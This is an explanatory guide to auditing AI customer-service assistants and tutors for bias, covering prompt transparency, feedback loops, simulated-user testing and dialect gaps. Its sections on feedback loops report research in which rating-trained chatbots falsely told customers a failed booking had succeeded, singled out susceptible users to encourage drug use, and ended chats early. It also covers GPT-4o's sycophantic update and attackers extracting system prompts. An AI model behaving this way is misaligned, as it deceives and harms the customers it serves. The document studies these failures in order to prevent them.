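Keeping prompts secret gives limited protection, because prompts leak. *Prompt Governance?* quotes research that found attackers could extract prompts despite existing defences, and Lin and colleagues could study 88 products largely because other people had already extracted their prompts. A bank should write its prompt assuming that customers will eventually read it. It should leave out passwords and other secrets, and a fraud limit is safer in ordinary software that checks the model's requests.

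The main argument for publishing system prompts is that users otherwise have no way to know whose interests the instructions serve. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out that users may also blame the model for something the deployer chose. Lin and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly 90% of users wanted more transparency about system prompts. Few users would probably read 30,000 characters of one, but journalists and researchers would. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI put Grok's prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, after the incident in May 2025. Outsiders can therefore date edits, such as the instruction xAI added on 12 July 2025 that answers should not stem from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

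Without a public record, outsiders can see that a chatbot's answers have changed but can only guess why. On 29 September 2026 the US government launched a chatbot on America.gov. When asked about fraud in the 2020 election, it said that official assessments had found none large enough to change the result. The next day it answered the same question by saying that it did not comment on past elections. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the administration had changed the chatbot's settings. The chatbot still contradicted President Trump's claim about inflation.

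A published prompt doesn't show the retrieved documents, the user's profile or the model's training, and it may not match the prompt in use, as happened when Grok's old instructions returned. Lin and colleagues propose that independent auditors review prompts in confidence and publish only whether each one passed. This would protect trade secrets, but the public would have to trust the auditor and the standard.

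A bank could publish the parts of its prompt that cover persona, refusals, ranking and sales, with a dated list of changes, and show an auditor the rest along with a sample of logs. A public body has a stronger case for publishing nearly all of its prompt, because it has few commercial secrets to protect and people often can't go to another provider.

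## Auditing feedback loops

When a bank or its vendor uses customers' reactions to change an assistant's later answers, this feedback loop can introduce a bias that the assistant didn't have at launch. This can happen even if nobody retrains the model, because staff who rewrite a prompt to raise a score are acting on the preferences of whoever supplied it.

Staff can find the loops by listing every reaction the bank records, who looks at it and what they change as a result. For each one, they need to know whose reactions are missing and how the assistant could raise the score without helping the customer.

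### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Few people rate an answer, and those who do are not typical. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people can give to messages from Meta's chatbot. About 0.1% of messages received one. The hearts clustered in chats about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. People often used them to end a conversation warmly, so customers disputing a late fee probably send very few.

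Groups can also differ in how often they rate their chats. Suppose customers writing in a second language make up 20% of the bank's users and have 200 of every 1,000 chats. They rate 4% of their chats, while everyone else rates 10%. The bank gets 8 ratings from second-language customers and 80 from the rest, so 20% of its users supply about 9% of the ratings.

To correct those shares, the bank reweights the ratings. It divides each group's share of chats by its share of ratings, which gives a weight of 2.2 for second-language customers and 0.88 for everyone else. But this assumes that the people who rate are like the people in their group who don't. Suppose the assistant fails in half of its chats with second-language customers, who rate 6% of the chats that helped them and 2% of those that didn't. For every 200 of these chats, the bank sees six thumbs up and two thumbs down. Among other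 customers, 90% of chats go well and 90% of ratings are thumbs up.

| | Second-language customers | Everyone else | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up, unweighted | 75% | 90% | 89% |
| Thumbs up, reweighted | 75% | 90% | 87% |
| Chats that actually went well | 50% | 90% | 82% |

Reweighting removes only about a quarter of the error. It can't recover the views of people who left without rating, and it makes the total depend more heavily on eight ratings. Staff would learn more by reading a random sample of unrated chats from each group. In this example, they would find that about half of the unrated chats from second-language customers were failures.

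A model trained on ratings learns to produce whatever attracts them. Han and colleagues built a second model to predict which messages would get a heart, then trained versions of the chatbot partly to maximise the predicted hearts. In a live test, the version that gave these predictions the most weight received 28% more hearts, but its helpfulness score, which came from a model trained on expert judgements, fell by 16%. A version that gave them less weight received 9.7% more hearts and its helpfulness score fell by 4%, so a developer can limit the damage by giving ratings less weight. Hearts were rare, so the 28% increase amounted to about 280 extra hearts per million messages.

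### Satisfaction scores

A survey at the end of a chat misses customers who have already given up. Its ratings also mix the quality of the answer with whether the customer got what they wanted. A customer who is correctly refused a refund may give the assistant one star, while one who gets a refund against the bank's policy may give it five. Han and colleagues found that their prediction model sometimes penalised valid refusals, and filtering its training data barely helped. An assistant tuned to raise satisfaction could learn to promise refunds too freely, or to express so much sympathy that the customer misses the refusal.

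Satisfaction scores are more informative when the bank compares customers who got the same result. If fluent writers give a correct refusal three stars and second-language customers give it one, the explanation may be less clear to them. Staff should also check the accuracy of a sample of five-star answers, particularly those about pensions.

People can prefer answers that are bad for them. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises work by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, on sycophantic answers, which tell people what they want to hear. Such answers made people less willing to repair a conflict with someone else, but made them trust, prefer and depend on the AI more. The most harmful advice assistant could therefore get the best reviews.

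### Cases closed without a human

Many organisations track the share of cases that the assistant closes without passing them to an employee, because each case closed this way saves money. A customer who gives up counts as a success in this figure. The figure also leaves out what happens next, such as a phone call, a formal complaint or a closed account.

Suppose the assistant closes 80% of fluent writers' cases and 85% of second-language customers' cases. Within a week, 10% of the fluent writers' closed cases come back by phone or in a new chat, compared with 30% for second-language customers. The share that stays closed is then 72% for fluent writers and about 60% for second-language customers, so second-language customers are getting worse service despite their higher closure rate. These figures still overstate how many problems were solved, because some customers with unsolved problems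 never come back. Phoning a few dozen customers whose cases appear closed would give a better estimate.

An assistant can raise its closure rate by solving problems, but also by making employees hard to reach or ending chats early. The chatbots trained by Han and colleagues drifted towards ending chats, although they were rewarded for hearts. In the version with the strongest incentive, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still typing. The chatbots also asked about half as many follow-up questions. A bank's assistant that stopped asking follow-up questions would give the worst service to people whose first message was incomplete, who may often be people who find writing difficult.

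### A/B tests and the flattering GPT-4o update

In an A/B test, an organisation gives randomly chosen users a new version of the assistant and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but the test still misses users who don't react and effects that appear after it ends. Average results can also hide harm to a small group of users.

Suppose a new prompt raises the thumbs-up share from 90% to 93% among most of the bank's customers but lowers it from 75% to 55% among second-language customers. If the groups rate as often as before, the overall share rises by 0.9 percentage points, so the new prompt appears better. With reweighting, the share falls by 1.6 points.

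In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a new reward in training. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, but it called this an early assessment and did not measure how much each change contributed. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

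The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the company launched it because users had responded well. The ratings used in training and the reactions in the A/B test both favoured answers that people enjoyed. A bank has the same problem if it uses customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train a model and to evaluate it. It needs at least one measure that customers' approval can't raise, such as the accuracy of answers that staff have checked.

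### Automated quality scoring

Call centre supervisors have traditionally reviewed fewer than 5% of calls. A language model can score every call, whether an employee or an AI assistant handled it, but its judgement is then used in place of the reactions of everyone involved. Staff, or an assistant trained on the scores, will adapt to whatever scores well.

*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested 18 models on 3,000 real call transcripts. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the employee greeted the customer. The researchers then changed a detail that should not matter, such as the employee's name, and asked again. Depending on the model, between 5.4% and 13.0% of the answers changed.

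| What the researchers changed | Average share of answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Notes from earlier coaching | 16.4% |
| Description of the customer, such as "VIP" | 9.6% |
| Employee's past scores | 9.0% |
| Name and phrases suggesting ethnicity or religion | 9.2% to 9.7% |
| Name alone, suggesting ethnicity or religion | 6.0% to 6.3% |

Coaching notes can also create a feedback loop. If one review describes an employee as lacking empathy, that note may lead the model to mark down the employee's next call, which produces another critical note. A bank can break the loop by removing past notes, past scores, names and customer status from the scoring model's input.

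Some of the changed answers were random. DeepSeek-R1 changed 10.9% of its answers when the details changed, but also 9.0% when nothing did. For Claude Sonnet 4 the figures were 5.4% and 1.3%, so most of its changes were probably responses to the details. These rates come from older models, and they measure instability, not which group was treated worse. Telling eight of the models to be fair had effects ranging from a slight increase in the rate to a drop of 4.2 percentage points.

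Accuracy was a poor guide to stability. GPT-4o mini agreed with human reviewers on 79% of questions but changed 10.9% of its answers. GPT-5 mini, on its low reasoning setting, agreed with them on 81% and changed 6.3%.

### Reusing logs for training

Logs are a cheap source of realistic training examples, but keeping only the chats that customers liked can underrepresent some groups. In the example of the uneven ratings, the bank would keep 78 chats with a thumbs up, only six of them from second-language customers, so a group with 20% of the chats would supply 8% of the examples. Keeping only closed cases would train the model on chats in which the customer gave up. It is safer to sample chats from every group regardless of rating and have staff correct the answers before training.

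Training on ratings can also teach a model to treat some users worse than others. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs up and thumbs down from users simulated by language models. In one experiment, only 2% of users would reward a chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background and encouraged the harmful behaviour, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

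In another experiment, simulated customers asked a chatbot for help with a booking, and the booking tool failed without the customers seeing it. Admitting the failure tended to earn a thumbs down, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but began to talk customers out of booking, for example by asking whether they wanted to travel in such bad weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little change after training.

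These experiments used small models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and the researchers designed the simulated users' reactions to be exploitable. Later evidence from Meta and OpenAI comes from real users and shows milder effects. Models became more cheerful or flattering, but the evidence does not show them singling out susceptible people. Still, an average over all customers could not reveal harm to 2% of them, so the bank should read chats from customers it has already identified as vulnerable. It can also check every claim that a refund is on its way against the payment records.

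### When people absorb a model's bias

The bank's own employees can also be part of a feedback loop. Suppose the assistant recommends whether to refund a fee, an employee approves or changes the recommendation, and the bank treats the final decision as the correct answer when it next trains the model. This works only if the employee's judgement stays independent of the assistant's recommendation.

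*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether a model amplifies bias in the human answers it is trained on. Fifty people briefly saw sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

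New participants then did the same task, giving their own answer each time before seeing the model's, so they could not just copy it. They had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they saw any of the model's answers. This rose to 56.3% on average once they were seeing them, and to 61.4% by the final block of trials. When participants saw other people's answers instead of the model's, their own did not detectably drift.

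The model exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with a three-point bias towards "more sad", it reproduced that bias, but when the labels were random with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and routine approvals are noisy labels too, so having two reviewers agree on an example before using it for training may reduce this exaggeration as well as remove individual mistakes.

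People also misjudged the model's influence. In a task about moving dots, participants thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although both had influenced them equally. The accurate algorithm did improve their judgement, which is a reason to keep giving employees good advice.

Applying a refund policy is very different from judging faces for half a second, and employees who can consult written rules may drift less. The researchers also didn't train another model on the second set of people's answers, so they predicted growth over many rounds from only one. The bank can check for drift by hiding the assistant's recommendation in a random 5% of cases. If employees' decisions on those cases move towards the assistant's past recommendations over the months, with no change in policy, the employees may be absorbing its bias. These cases are also the safest ones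 to use for training.

### A monitoring routine

The bank should monitor a few measures that the assistant can't easily improve by pleasing or discouraging customers. The limits and timings below are a starting point for a busy assistant. An assistant with fewer users needs longer periods to collect enough cases.

| Measure | Split by | How often | When to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the assistant claims to have taken but the records don't show | Type of action, language | Daily | A second confirmed case with the same cause |
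| Closed cases that return within seven days | Language, channel, age band | Weekly | The gap exceeds its limit two weeks running |
| Refunds and transfers to staff, for the same kind of fault | Language, age band, area | Monthly | The gap exceeds the release limit and a case review finds no good reason |
| Accuracy of a random sample of answers, including unrated ones | Language, answer type | Monthly | Accuracy for any group falls below the level required at launch |
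| Matched-pair test on the live assistant | Name, writing style | Monthly and after every change | The gap exceeds the release limit again on new cases |

Requiring a second result guards against false alarms, which are likely with so many comparisons. But, as before launch, one confirmed case should be enough when an answer could cause serious and permanent harm.

Many organisations do not record ethnicity, disability or first language. The matched-pair test needs no personal data, because the tester supplies the cue. To check real outcomes, the bank can split results by information it already has, such as the language of the chat or the length of the first message. It can also ask a random sample of customers to state their group voluntarily, and keep the replies where neither the assistant nor the employees handling cases can see them.

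Another option is to estimate group membership from names or postcodes, after checking that data protection law allows it. Such estimates usually make a gap look smaller than it is:

observed gap = true gap × (share of group members in the "likely" category − share in the "unlikely" category)

If 70% of customers in the "likely" postcodes belong to the group and 10% elsewhere do, a true gap of 10 points appears as 6. An estimated gap just below the limit is therefore still a reason to investigate. This calculation assumes that the assistant treats group members the same way wherever they live.

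Complaints can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure. In *LLM-based Models for Detecting Emerging Topics in Service Feedback*, Tavakoli, Bankey and Bravo (2026) used language models to sort a tax authority's multilingual feedback into topics and track how these changed across demographic groups. If complaints about unexplained refusals start to rise in one group, staff know which chats to read. The method does not detect bias directly, and it can't help with groups that rarely complain.

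A halt can mean restoring the previous version or sending only the affected type of question to employees. OpenAI finished releasing its GPT-4o update on a Friday and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, then on Monday began a full rollback to the old model, which took about 24 hours. A bank that depends on a vendor should rehearse a rollback and time it. It should also name someone who can order a halt without the sales team's approval. OpenAI now says it will block a launch over testers' concerns even when the A/B results look good, and experienced employees should be able to stop a live assistant for similar reasons.

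After a halt, the bank should use the logs to find customers who received the faulty answers and correct any decisions that followed. It should also keep the ratings and chats from that period out of later training, or the next version may learn the same fault.

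## Testing a customer service assistant

A matched-pair test on a written complaint ends with a single decision, but a live assistant has to reach that decision through a conversation. Customers leave out dates, misread questions and lose patience, while the assistant looks up accounts, applies a policy and changes records. Any of these steps can disadvantage a group, so the bank needs to compare more than refund rates.

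### The outcomes to compare

| Outcome | What to record for each group | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Problem solved | Whether the account shows the right change afterwards | Customers may believe a false assurance |
| Money returned | Refunds that the policy requires and goodwill payments, separately | One total can hide a gap in either |
| Number of turns | Messages needed to reach a solution | A short chat may mean that the customer gave up |
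| Handover to a human | Who asked for it, whether the case needed it and what happened next | A handover can help a customer or just get rid of one |
| Tone | Whether replies address the customer's concern, as rated by people who don't know the customer's group | Counting polite words misses most of this |

The bank should check its own records to see whether the assistant solved the problem. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), simulated callers phoned 14 voice assistants about utility bills. The callers considered their goal met in 2,072 calls, but 54.2% of those calls failed a check of what the assistant had said and done. A caller who hears "your payment is recorded" can't see whether the assistant recorded the right amount.

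An automatic check can also be too strict, because it usually accepts only one final state of the database. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, asked 451 people to play customers of an airline or a shop. The participants judged that 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check were successful, and that 33% of those that passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. The bank should compare groups on both the automatic check and people's judgments, and have staff read the conversations where the two disagree.

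Handovers to a human need similar care. The assistants that Meyer and colleagues tested handed over 7.6% of angry callers and 4.1% of calm ones. No task required a handover, and the simulated callers had no instructions to ask for one. The angry and calm callers had different tasks, so anger may not have caused the difference.

### A gap that appeared with real people

The best evidence of a group disparity in this kind of conversation comes from Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to return, exchange or change orders through an assistant built on GPT-4o. Each person received four of 18 tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service assistants. The assistant succeeded if it made exactly the right changes to the orders and gave the customer all the required information.

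The American participants were White people who said their everyday English was mostly Standard American English and Black people who said theirs was mostly African American Vernacular English. The assistant succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with the first group and 39.4% with the second.

| Age | Standard American English | African American Vernacular English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 8.2 points |
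| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 12.3 points |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 18.7 points |

The overall gap remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. In the other three countries, where all participants were under 35, success rates ranged from 43.5% in Kenya to 46.2% in India. The differences between countries were not significant.

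Most groups had about 40 people, but the group of African American Vernacular English speakers aged 55 or over had only 22, who had at most 88 conversations in total. A rough calculation from the group sizes puts the true gap for that age group between about 6 and 31 points, so there is much better evidence that a gap exists than of how large it is.

The researchers did not tell the assistant anyone's race. They removed names from the instructions and gave everyone a generic email address, so the assistant could respond only to what people typed. Its most common mistake was to take the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging a lamp for the wrong model. This happened in 25.2% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.0% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The rates of missing or incorrect information in its answers were almost the same for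 both groups.

A bank that compared only the length of conversations and the assistant's politeness would have missed the gap. Conversations averaged 15.0 turns with one group and 14.9 with the other, and the assistant used polite words in 41.1% and 42.5% of its turns, respectively.

The study does not establish how much of the gap was the assistant's fault. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with real people and attributed 62.2% of the failures to the user, 24.5% to the assistant and 11.1% to both, but they did not split these figures by dialect. Participants were acting out written instructions, some of them long and full of conditions, and a person who misread one could fail even with a perfect assistant. But real customers also forget things and make ambiguous requests, and a good assistant would ask before changing an order.

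Seshadri and colleagues chose GPT-4o, released in May 2024, because it came out before τ-bench and so could not have been trained on its tasks. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, but the gap might not be smaller. Zhou and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5.2 with real people and found a success rate of 63.6%, but did not report results by dialect.

### Why simulated users hid the gap

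Companies often test assistants with simulated users because they are cheap and available at any hour. Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o as the simulated user to sort their 18 tasks into six levels of difficulty, with success rates from 0% to 100% and an average of 50%. That average almost exactly matches the result for speakers of Standard American English, but it is more than 10 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Testing with a single simulated population gives only one figure, so it can't show a difference between groups.

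An average can also look right when the results for individual tasks are wrong. The researchers measured this with

error = w₁|h₁ − s₁| + w₂|h₂ − s₂| + … + w₆|h₆ − s₆|

where h is the success rate with real people at one level of difficulty, s is the rate with simulated users, and w is that level's share of the human conversations. The error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Some of it is probably chance, because five runs per task are too few to measure difficulty well. Chance is less likely to explain the difference between the dialects, since both groups drew on the same tasks.

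Simulated users are also easier to serve. They used polite words in 39.2% of their turns, about twice the rate of real people. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users tend to give names and order numbers at the start and push back less when the assistant makes a mistake. Only 1.0% of one simulated user's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. With the best-performing simulated users, the assistant's success rate rose to 77.8%. An assistant that fails to ask for missing details will do well in a test with simulated users but badly with any group of people that tends to leave those details out.

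Telling a model to play a speaker of a particular dialect doesn't solve the problem. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, had models continue 100 excerpts from interviews with speakers of the dialect. The models used fewer of the dialect's features than the speakers did, and their replies were rather uniform. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning enabled recognised the features best but used them least.

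Other changes to the instructions had mixed effects. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated users to be less polite, the error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated users Indian names and a home in Mumbai reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the equivalent change for Kenyan participants increased it by 8.6 points. The model used to simulate the customer also affected the results. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, the same assistant succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

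### Why written complaints showed much smaller gaps

The 11-point gap is much larger than any in the study by Priest, where no group gap in payments exceeded half a point. This is partly because GPT-4o-mini paid money on only 8.6% of Priest's complaints, and gaps in percentage points tend to be smaller when an outcome is rare. But the gap is also larger in relative terms. Speakers of African American Vernacular English had 22% fewer successes, while the largest gap in Priest's study was about 5% fewer payments for the worse-off group.

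The age of the model can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini is only two months newer than GPT-4o.

The number of steps probably matters more. The GPT-4o assistant took an average of 7.4 actions per conversation, and one wrong action could spoil the result. If each action had the same independent chance of being right, success rates of 50.6% and 39.4% would correspond to about 91% and 88% per action. A three-point gap at each step would become an 11-point gap by the end. Three points is still well above half a point, so something else is probably involved.

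The most likely explanation is the difference between real writers and rewritten text. Priest's versions of a complaint contained nearly the same information, but real people differ in what they mention as well as how they phrase it. Priest also did not test African American Vernacular English. De Timmerman and colleagues cite an experiment in which inserting dialect features by rule lowered models' scores much less than having people rewrite the text. Artificial text may therefore understate the effect of a dialect.

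One experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would recruit speakers of both dialects and show each person the same service problem in a short silent video, so that nobody could copy the wording of the instructions. Each person would write a complaint, which the model would rule on in one step, and then pursue a similar problem in a live chat. The researchers would also have a model rewrite one standard complaint in both dialects. They would run every test with both GPT-4o and a current model, randomly assigning each person to one of the two for the live chat.

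| Where the gap appears | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| In decisions on people's own complaints, but not on the rewrites | What real people write or leave out |
| In the chats, but not in the single decisions | Mistakes that build up over many turns |
| With GPT-4o, but not with the current model | The age of the model |

An editor who doesn't know the writers' groups could then add any missing facts to the complaints without changing the wording. If that closed the gap, the missing facts would be the cause, and the bank could fix it by having the assistant ask more questions.

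### Quiet customers and insistent ones

The result can also depend on how assertive the customer is. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) built 2,500 scenarios from public complaints to airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops and delivery services. Simulated customers revealed their stories gradually, in four styles that combined assertive or passive behaviour with a warm or cold manner. The assistants often waited for passive customers to send another message instead of asking what had gone wrong, and they could give in too easily to very aggressive ones.

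In one conversation, a traveller had paid $399 for a lounge membership that didn't cover the trip. The assistant, built on Qwen3-32B, had instructions that capped such credits at $200. It offered $50, then $200 after the traveller objected, and $300 after the traveller mentioned disputing the charge with the card company. It then cut its offer back to $200, and the traveller left to file a complaint.

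Assistants also offered money before customers had fully explained the problem. In 92% of conversations, Qwen3-32B made its first offer in its opening reply, when customers had revealed on average less than a fifth of the relevant facts. When assistants received all the facts at the start, their scores for fair treatment, fair process and fair outcome all rose. Customers who volunteer little therefore tend to get worse service from an assistant that doesn't ask for more detail.

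If an assistant offers more to customers who object, groups that complain differently can receive different amounts. Suppose 1,000 customers from each of two groups dispute the same £35 fee, and the assistant offers £20 only to those who object to its first answer. If 60% of one group and 30% of the other object, the first group receives £12,000 in total and the second £6,000. Testing only a matched pair of opening messages would not reveal this gap, because it arises after the assistant's first answer.

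Ng and colleagues used only simulated customers and did not compare demographic groups. Seshadri and colleagues found some evidence that conversational habits differ between groups. Nigerian participants asked a question in 4.3% of their turns, compared with 14.5% for Standard American English speakers of the same age. Success rates did not differ significantly between these two groups, so the bank should measure how its own customers behave and how that affects their results.

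A written procedure may make the assistant fairer. When Ng and colleagues gave GPT-5 a written procedure, its average fairness score rose from 3.45 to 3.92 out of 5, but adding example cases reduced the score to 3.58. The bank's procedure could require the assistant to find out what happened before offering money, and to make the same offer whether or not the customer objects. If a model scores the results, it should come from a different developer than the assistant, because all four judging models in the study favoured answers from their own model family.

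### A test plan

The bank can combine three kinds of test, because two take little work but can't show how real customers fare, and the third is realistic but takes too much work to run on every change to the assistant.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted pairs | Whether one cue or one objection changes the outcome | How people from a group really write and react |
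| Simulated users | Where long conversations break down, and whether pressure changes the offer | The size of a gap between real groups |
| Small panel of real customers | Failures that nobody scripted, and whether simulated results hold for people | Small gaps, or proof that no gap exists |

For the scripted pairs, testers can save a conversation at a chosen point and change only the customer's next message. The customer might accept a refusal in one version and object to it in the other. Longer scripts often stop making sense as soon as the assistant gives an unexpected reply, and starting both versions from the same saved point avoids this. People who speak a dialect should write the dialect versions.

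Testers should use at least two models to simulate users, and instruct them to withhold some details until the assistant asks. They should run each case several times with a quiet user and several times with an insistent one. In the calls studied by Meyer and colleagues, the median assistant had a mix of passes and failures over three attempts on 45 of the 100 tasks, although the background noise also varied.

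A phone line needs its own tests for accents and background noise. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) found that adding varied accents lowered success on retail tasks by an average of 10 points, with drops ranging from 1 point for Google's system to 18 for xAI's. These figures are only indicative because the voices were synthetic. Noise may matter even more. In tests by Meyer and colleagues, a television in the background cut task completion from 38.7% to 8.6%, which would hurt customers who have no quiet room to call from. Text results can't replace either test, since Ray and colleagues found that text assistants completed 82.0% of tasks in Korean, while voice assistants completed 40.9%.

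Zhou and colleagues recommend giving people a smaller set of tasks that covers every type of request and both easy and hard cases, then checking whether the conclusions from simulation still hold. The panel might include 20 people from each of two groups, with each person doing four tasks on dummy accounts. A panel of this size would reliably detect only gaps of about 25 points or more. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 11-point gap that Seshadri and colleagues found, the bank would need about 100 people per group, assuming that each person's results are only weakly related to one another.

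If the scripted pairs show no gap but the panel's success rates differ by 15 points, the bank should delay the launch and recruit more people. The difference could be due to chance or to something real customers do that the scripts left out. Reading the panel's failed conversations is the quickest way to find out what that is, and the testers can then add it to the scripts.

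## Testing tutors, graders and school counselling assistants

Two bank customers with the same complaint should get the same refund, but a good teacher treats students differently on purpose. One student needs only a hint, while another needs to see the whole method again. A test that counted every difference in treatment as a fault would reject good tutors, so a school has to find out what the differences depend on.

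The possible harm varies with the use, and so does the right comparison.

| Use | What bias can do to a student | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | Leave them stuck, or do their thinking for them | How often the tutor notices mistakes, gives hints and gives away answers |
| Written feedback | Tell them about spelling but never about their argument | What each comment is about, and whether it suggests a real improvement |
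| Grading | Cost them marks for something outside the mark scheme | Marks for the same content in different writing styles |
| Advice on courses | Steer them away from a course they could have passed | The level recommended for the same school record |

### Separating adaptation from stereotype

A tutor should adapt to evidence of what a student can do, not to the student's group. A tester can check this by changing the two separately. Suppose a school gives its tutor a student's last five answers, mostly right in one version and mostly wrong in another. It combines each version with two descriptions of the student's first language, then counts how many of the tutor's replies break the problem into smaller steps. The results might look like this:

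| Student's first language | Last five answers mostly right | Last five answers mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 70% |
| Another language | 45% | 72% |

The tutor breaks problems down far more often for students who are struggling, as the school would want. But among students who are doing well, it does so 15 points more often if their first language isn't English, so those students may spend the lesson on steps they don't need. Averaging the two columns would shrink the gap to 8.5 points and hide which students it affects.

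Some labels contain useful information. A student who is learning English may need definitions of technical terms, but that is no reason to say less about the student's argument. The school can replace the label with an instruction such as "define technical terms" and check that the rest of the answer stays the same.

### Tutoring

*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested five tutors on 907 maths questions and 500 each in physics and chemistry, with a smaller sample for GPT-5-mini. Llama 3.1 8B played a struggling, unmotivated student, with the same instructions every time. The only thing that changed was a phrase in the tutor's prompt giving the student's sex, immigration background, first language or family income.

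Another model judged whether each reply recognised the student's mistake, gave away the answer, broke the problem into steps, left the student something to work out and corrected mistakes gently. Three researchers also labelled 180 replies, and the model's agreement with them ranged from 0.79 to 1.00, depending on the behaviour.

To compare two groups, Zhao and colleagues took the difference in score on each question and ranked the differences by size:

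r = (sum of ranks favouring group A − sum of ranks favouring group B) / sum of both

The value of r is 0 if the differences balance out, and 1 or −1 if they all favour one group. The researchers treated an r of 0.10 in either direction as large enough to matter.

First language and immigration produced the largest gaps, mostly in physics. The first-language gap in physics, averaged over the five behaviours regardless of direction, was 0.281 for a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.206 for GPT-5-mini. In maths, the labels mainly affected whether tutors broke problems into steps and left students something to do. In physics and chemistry, they had more effect on how gently tutors corrected mistakes.

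More capable tutors were not fairer. Llama 3.1 8B's gap exceeded 0.10 in only one of 12 combinations of subject and student characteristic, while Qwen2.5 7B's did in seven. But when the prompt gave only a student's name, Llama's gap reached 0.205, higher than any of GPT-5-mini's results with names. The test used only four names (Michael, Jessica, Wei and Ji-Yoon), so some of these effects may be specific to one name.

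The averages ignore direction, so they don't show which students got worse tutoring, and chance alone pushes them above zero. By a rough calculation, an unbiased tutor would typically get a gap of 0.08 or 0.09 on any one behaviour if two versions differ on 100 questions. Gaps near 0.10 may therefore be noise, but chance is a much less likely explanation for an average of 0.281 over five behaviours.

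One of the five tutors, TutorRL-7B, is a version of Qwen2.5 7B that its developers trained further with rewards for good teaching. Comparing it with the original Qwen model shows how that training affected the gaps.

| Gap between groups | Qwen2.5 7B | TutorRL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of corrections, physics | 0.294 | 0.163 |
| Giving away answers, chemistry | 0.121 | 0.045 |
| Recognising mistakes, physics | 0.150 | 0.212 |
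| First language, all behaviours, maths | 0.069 | 0.144 |
| First language, all behaviours, chemistry | 0.114 | 0.177 |

Optimising for particular teaching behaviours moved the inequality to other behaviours instead of removing it. Rewarding a tutor for teaching well on average does nothing to make it teach everyone equally well. This result comes from only one pair of models, and another training method might do better. Still, a school shouldn't accept a vendor's claim that its tutor teaches well as evidence that it teaches equally.

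A tutor that guides some groups of students less often after mistakes may hold back their learning, while giving them shorter explanations may do little harm. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), students learned more when an AI tutor guided them to the right answer after each error, although practice took nearly twice as long. Written explanations of the errors did not reliably work better than showing only the correct answer.

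Simpler measures can also identify different groups as affected. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) tested four models on explanations for Indian and American students and found that family income had the most widespread effect. On one set of questions, GPT-4o-mini's explanations for high-income Indian students were 0.43 school grades harder to read than those for low-income Indian students. Income had a smaller effect on teaching behaviour in the study by Zhao and colleagues. Simpler wording isn't necessarily worse, but family income isn't evidence of what a student can understand.

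Like simulated customers, simulated students behave differently from real people. For example, they may make different mistakes and ask for help at different points. A school copying this test should have teachers read some of the conversations and run the same tests more than once.

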